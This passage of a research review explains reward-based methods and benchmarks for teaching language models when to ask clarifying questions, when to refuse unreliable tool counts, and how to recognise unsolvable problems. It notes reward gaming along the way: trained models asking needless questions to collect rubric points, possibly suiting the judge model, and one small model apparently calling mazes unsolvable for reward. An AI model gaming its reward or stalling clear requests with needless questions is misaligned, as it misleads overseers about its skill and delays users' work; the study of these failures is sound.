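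The instruction "Ask if the request is ambiguous" helps only a model that can recognise ambiguity. Otherwise, the model may just ask more about everything, as GPT-4o did when He and colleagues told it to look for conflicting constraints. The instruction also doesn't identify the missing fact.

Careful prompt wording can reduce needless questions. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) used an ask-first prompt that told the model to answer directly if nothing was missing. With this prompt, Qwen2.5-7B obtained all the missing facts for 50.3% of incomplete problems, up from 21.4%. In a small separate test, it still answered every clear task directly.

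A prompt had a much larger effect in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026). The agents had to count records in a catalogue, such as tumour samples that had passed quality control. The researchers made the catalogue ignore or misapply part of a query while reporting success, so the agent received a plausible but usually wrong number.

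Checking that the counts of passing and non-passing tumour samples add up to the total can expose this. If the catalogue ignores the quality filter and returns 120 every time, the check fails because 120 + 120 ≠ 120.

Seven open-weight models gave wrong counts in 74.0% of the runs with a fault. Warning them that the count had failed the check reduced this only to 70.1%. Combining the warning with a prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" reduced it to 18.2%, although individual models ranged from 0% to 59%. With the prompt alone, the rate was 73.3%.

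This result is compatible with the failure of prompts on PACIFIC because the warning had already identified the problem. The agents knew which number was unreliable, and the same reply was suitable every time. With an ambiguous request, a model has to find the gap and write a question about it. (The prompt also did more than give permission. It told the agents not to trust tools blindly and to say the count couldn't be determined if they couldn't confirm it.)

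The prompt mainly replaced wrong answers with no answer, but it also reduced correct counts in the faulty runs, from 14.1% with the warning alone to 5.0% with the prompt added. Among newer models, adding the prompt to the warning reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong answers from 11.3% to 2.3%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's only from 63.2% to 45.1%. Software that withheld any count that failed the check was more reliable, reducing the open-weight models' wrong answers to 1.7%.

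Dip and colleagues also trained a small model to refuse unreliable counts. The model refused them even when the type of fault was new, but only when it had the result of the check. Training can't replace evidence that the model doesn't have, but the evidence that a request is incomplete is often in the request itself, and a model can learn to detect it.

### How training by reward works

The four training methods below all use a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation:

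1. The model attempts the same request several times. If it asks a question, a simulated user may reply.
2. A scoring rule gives each attempt a reward.
3. The training program compares each reward with the group's average.
4. It adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

If four attempts earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so the program reinforces the first two and discourages the others. If all four earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from comparing them.

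Training on examples of good conversations is simpler, but it worked less well. After this training, the Qwen model on PACIFIC gave better answers but never asked a question. In Zhao, Fang and Cheng's experiments, this kind of training made a model ask more questions but cut its score on a set of health conversations from 0.526 to 0.247.

Training with rewards also has a weakness, because the model learns whatever earns points, even if that isn't the skill the researchers intended. All four methods used models with at most 9 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger ones.

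### Points for each missing fact

Zhao and colleagues created AskBench by turning ordinary questions with known answers into conversations. For half of the test items, a language model removes or blurs important details and lists what is missing. For example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain becomes a question about "a patient" with chest pain. The list, or rubric, includes his age, his medical history and the sudden onset.

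For the other half, the language model keeps the original facts but adds a confident false claim. In one example, the user states that the diabetes drug metformin works mainly by stimulating insulin secretion, and the tested model must correct this claim to meet the rubric. The test has 400 problems of each kind, drawn from mathematics, medicine, science and general reasoning.

The rubric also supplies the training reward. A judge model reads each turn and awards points:

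| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers when it should be asking | −2.0 |
| Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the list | +0.8 |
| Asks about the whole list | +1.0 |
| Gives a correct final answer | +1.0 |
| Gives a wrong final answer | −1.0 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2.0 |

Zhao and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one on missing facts and one on false premises:

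| Test and measure | Before training | Trained on missing facts | Trained on false premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facts: correct answers | 33.2% | 61.5% | 61.7% |
| Missing facts: whole list resolved | 21.4% | 67.9% | 80.7% |
| Missing facts: needless further questions | 0.3% | 3.0% | 14.1% |
| False premises: correct answers | 44.3% | 62.8% | 54.8% |
| False premises: whole list resolved | 18.8% | 64.1% | 89.4% |
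| False premises: needless further questions | 0.8% | 21.0% | 46.3% |

Both versions gave more correct answers and resolved more of the listed points. The version trained on false premises corrected them most often, but the other version answered more of the false-premise questions correctly, so correcting a premise is evidently not enough to solve the problem.

Many of the listed details may not have been essential. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 56.7% of the missing-fact questions correctly, even though it resolved the whole list in only 12.4% of cases. A model that earns points for every item may learn to ask about details that don't affect the answer. As written, the reward also gives full credit for asking again about a fact the user already supplied.

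Another gap in the training is that it used only requests with something missing or false, so the models never practised recognising a complete one. This showed on IN3, a separate set of vague and clear tasks. The version trained on missing facts asked for clarification on 94.1% of the vague tasks, up from 64.7%, but the share of clear tasks it answered directly fell from 100% to 62.5%. These percentages are rough, since they match a sample of 17 vague and 8 clear tasks.

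Although the training questions came from mathematics and medicine, the model's accuracy on graduate-level science questions with missing facts rose from 9.0% to 46.3%. On the mathematics problems from QuestBench, it rose from 32.0% to 53.9%. People had removed the facts from those problems, so the model hadn't merely learned to recognise the style of AskBench's automatic rewriting. But both tests contained only incomplete problems, so they didn't measure whether the model had learned when not to ask.

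The same judge model gave the rewards, scored the test and simulated the user, so the trained models may have learned partly to suit that judge. Some scores are suspiciously high. For example, the small model trained on false premises scored 99.2% on complete medical questions, compared with 94.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Other judges agreed with 96–98% of the final verdicts in a sample of 50 conversations, but all of those conversations were about missing facts. None of the checks used real people as users.

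### Credit for what the reply reveals

A rubric rewards a question for covering a topic. CIGAsk, the training method by Li and colleagues, rewards it for obtaining useful information. Their reward for a conversation with one question has three parts:

*R* = *F* + *αG* + *B*

*F* is the score for the final answer. *G* measures how much the user's reply helps a fixed reference model predict the correct answer *y*:

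*G* = ln *P*(*y* | conversation with the reply) − ln *P*(*y* | conversation without the reply)

*B* is a reward or penalty for the decision to ask:

- +*ρ* if the request is ambiguous and the model asks
- −*ρ* if the request is ambiguous and the model doesn't ask
- −*ρ* if the request is clear and the model asks
- 0 if the request is clear and the model doesn't ask

Li and colleagues set both *α* and *ρ* to 0.3 and limited *G* to values between −0.5 and 2.

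Suppose the reference model gives the correct carryforward figure a probability of 0.2 before the user specifies a year and 0.8 afterwards. Then *G* = ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, and the question earns 0.3 × 1.39 ≈ 0.42. If the model then answers correctly, its total is 1 + 0.42 + 0.3 = 1.72. Other actions earn less:

| Request | What the model does | *F* | *αG* | *B* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Asks which year, answers correctly | 1 | 0.42 | 0.3 | 1.72 |
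| Ambiguous | Asks for "more context", answers wrongly | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Ambiguous | Guesses correctly | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Ambiguous | Guesses wrongly | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | Answers correctly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clear | Asks needlessly, answers correctly | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.7 |

The totals show the incentives but not exactly how training adjusts the model. The training program scales the credit for questions separately and applies it to the question itself, so a good question can get credit even if the final answer is wrong.

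With this reward, Qwen2.5-7B asked for clarification on 87.3% of the ambiguous PACIFIC questions and 26.0% of the clear ones, and its answer score was 0.795. Without *B*, it asked on only 17.1% of the ambiguous questions. Without *G*, it still asked on 76.3% of them, but its average score after asking fell from 0.768 to 0.700. *B* therefore mostly taught the model when to ask, and *G* made its clarifying questions more useful. The reference model also had to stay fixed. When the model in training calculated *G* for its own questions, its overall answer score was only 0.607.

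Most PACIFIC questions are clear, so a 26.0% false alarm rate produces many false alarms. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would ask for clarification on roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about three in five of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary. The same method did much better with Gemma-2-9B, which asked about 81.3% of ambiguous questions and 3.1% of clear ones. Li and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so chance may explain part of the difference.

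The model could have learned a shortcut, such as asking for the year whenever a question about a table doesn't include one. Li and colleagues tested it without further training on two sets of general-knowledge questions, TriviaQA and NQ Open. It asked for clarification on 5.6% of the TriviaQA questions and 9.4% of the NQ Open questions, so it hadn't learned to ask about everything. Its accuracy when it had to answer directly was about the same as before training. But these questions had no ambiguity labels, so the test couldn't show whether it asked about the right ones. Good results on two other sets of ambiguous questions don't rule out a shortcut either, because the researchers trained the model separately on each.

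The reward also depends on the simulated user. A question that got the user to reveal the answer would earn a high *G*, so Li and colleagues told GPT-4o, which played the user, never to give numbers. They also tried smaller models in that role. Qwen2.5-7B worked nearly as well as GPT-4o, but with Qwen2.5-3B the answer score fell to 0.677. The 3B model's reply matched what the user was supposed to want in only one of the eight cases they checked. Real users can also be mistaken or unclear, and Li and colleagues did not test the method with them.

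### Learning from disagreement between models

CIGAsk needs training questions that people have labelled as clear or ambiguous. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, replace these labels with a measure of uncertainty. Five different language models answer the same request, and a program groups the answers by meaning. If *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*, the uncertainty is the entropy

*E* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*.

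*E* is zero if all five answers agree and about 0.50 if one disagrees. Yang and colleagues count a request as needing clarification if *E* is at least 0.45, so any disagreement among the five answers is enough.

Models can also disagree when the user would accept any of their answers, so another model judges whether the request lacks essential information. This judgement conflicted with the measured uncertainty for 52.4% of the training requests. A third model decided those cases, so many of the training labels depend on its decision and not on the measured uncertainty alone.

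DeepSeek-V3 writes three candidate questions, each with an imagined reply from the user. The five models then answer the request again with each reply included, and the program keeps the question that reduces *E* most. Suppose a user asks for gift ideas and the five models suggest five different kinds of gift, so *E* = ln 5 ≈ 1.61. If learning the recipient's age leaves one group of three answers and one of two, *E* falls to 0.67, a gain of 0.94. If the models still suggest five different kinds of gift after learning the recipient's name, the gain is zero.

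Yang and colleagues used about 10,000 of these examples to train Llama-3.1-8B, first by imitation and then by reward. The trained model decides in one step, without consulting the other five. They tested it on three sets of requests that they hadn't used for training:

| Test set | Before training | CLAIM | Always asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClariLM-test | 61.4% | 81.9% | 61.9% |
| IN3 | 78.7% | 87.0% | 88.0% |
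| CLAMBER | 54.9% | 65.2% | 50.0% |

The figures show how often the model correctly decided whether to ask. The last column is calculated from the share of requests that need clarification. On IN3, CLAIM did no better than a model that asks every time. The other two sets give better evidence that the skill transfers, although the improvement on CLAMBER was modest. When the training labels came from entropy alone, the model got 48.6% right on CLAMBER, about the same as guessing.

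CLAIM's way of choosing questions could favour those that DeepSeek-V3 can easily answer when it plays the user, even though a real user might not know the answer. People who compared replies generally preferred CLAIM's to those of most smaller models, but the tests ended after one reply, so they don't show whether the user's answer to the question would lead to a better result.

### Recognising problems with no solution

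Asking the user for more information doesn't help if the request is impossible. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) train models to distinguish impossible problems from ones that are too hard for them.

The UnsolvableQA dataset includes solvable and impossible problems. To make an impossible mathematics problem, a language model takes a competition problem and its solution, plans a contradiction, and rewrites the problem to include it. A model then looks for the contradiction. If it fails to find one, it receives the plan and checks again. This second check is weaker because the model has been given the contradiction, but the researchers also checked the test problems by hand.

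Programs create the puzzles and prove which ones are impossible. For example, a program finds a junction that every route through a maze must cross, blocks it and confirms that no route remains. The other puzzles include combining four numbers to make 24 and finding a path that visits every point in a network once. The dataset has 637 problems for training and 899 for testing.

The model earns 1 point for solving a problem correctly or for correctly labelling it unsolvable. On a solvable problem, it earns 0 for a wrong answer and loses 0.5 points for labelling the problem unsolvable. It can also respond that a problem is beyond its ability, for a reward proportional to *τ* − *β*, where *τ* is a chosen threshold and *β* is the model's success rate on the problem during training. With a threshold of 30%, this response earns points on a problem the model solves 10% of the time, but loses points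 on one it solves 80% of the time.

Training raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on solvable problems from 43.4% to 69.4%, and the share of impossible problems the model recognised from 38.8% to 87.5%. Most of the gain came from puzzles. On mathematics, the share of impossible problems it recognised rose from 14.8% to 40.4%, while accuracy on solvable ones barely changed (67.9% to 69.6%).

A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, may have learned to call mazes unsolvable when it couldn't solve them. After training, it recognised 95.2% of the impossible easy mazes but solved none of the solvable ones. The main results don't show how many solvable mazes it called unsolvable, but the reward could encourage this. Calling every maze in the training set unsolvable would earn 59 points on the 59 impossible mazes and lose 50 on the 100 solvable ones, a net gain of 9, whereas giving wrong routes through the solvable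 ones would earn nothing. Answering that the mazes were too hard might have earned more, depending on the threshold and the size of the reward for that answer.

Peng and colleagues also found that the penalty for false rejections made the model stop refusing altogether unless it was combined with impossible examples. When combined with them, the penalty slightly reduced detection but improved accuracy on solvable problems.

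The main results only partly test whether the skill transfers, because the test puzzles were of the same kinds as the training puzzles. A model might have learned to spot signs of how the puzzles were made, such as a missing link in a network, instead of a general way to find contradictions. The mathematics test problems came from later competitions, but a language model had inserted the contradictions in the same way as in the training problems. The researchers also introduced two test sets outside these domains. There was no simulated user, and the reward required only the label "unsolvable", so a model could earn the full reward without explaining which constraints conflict or asking which one to relax.
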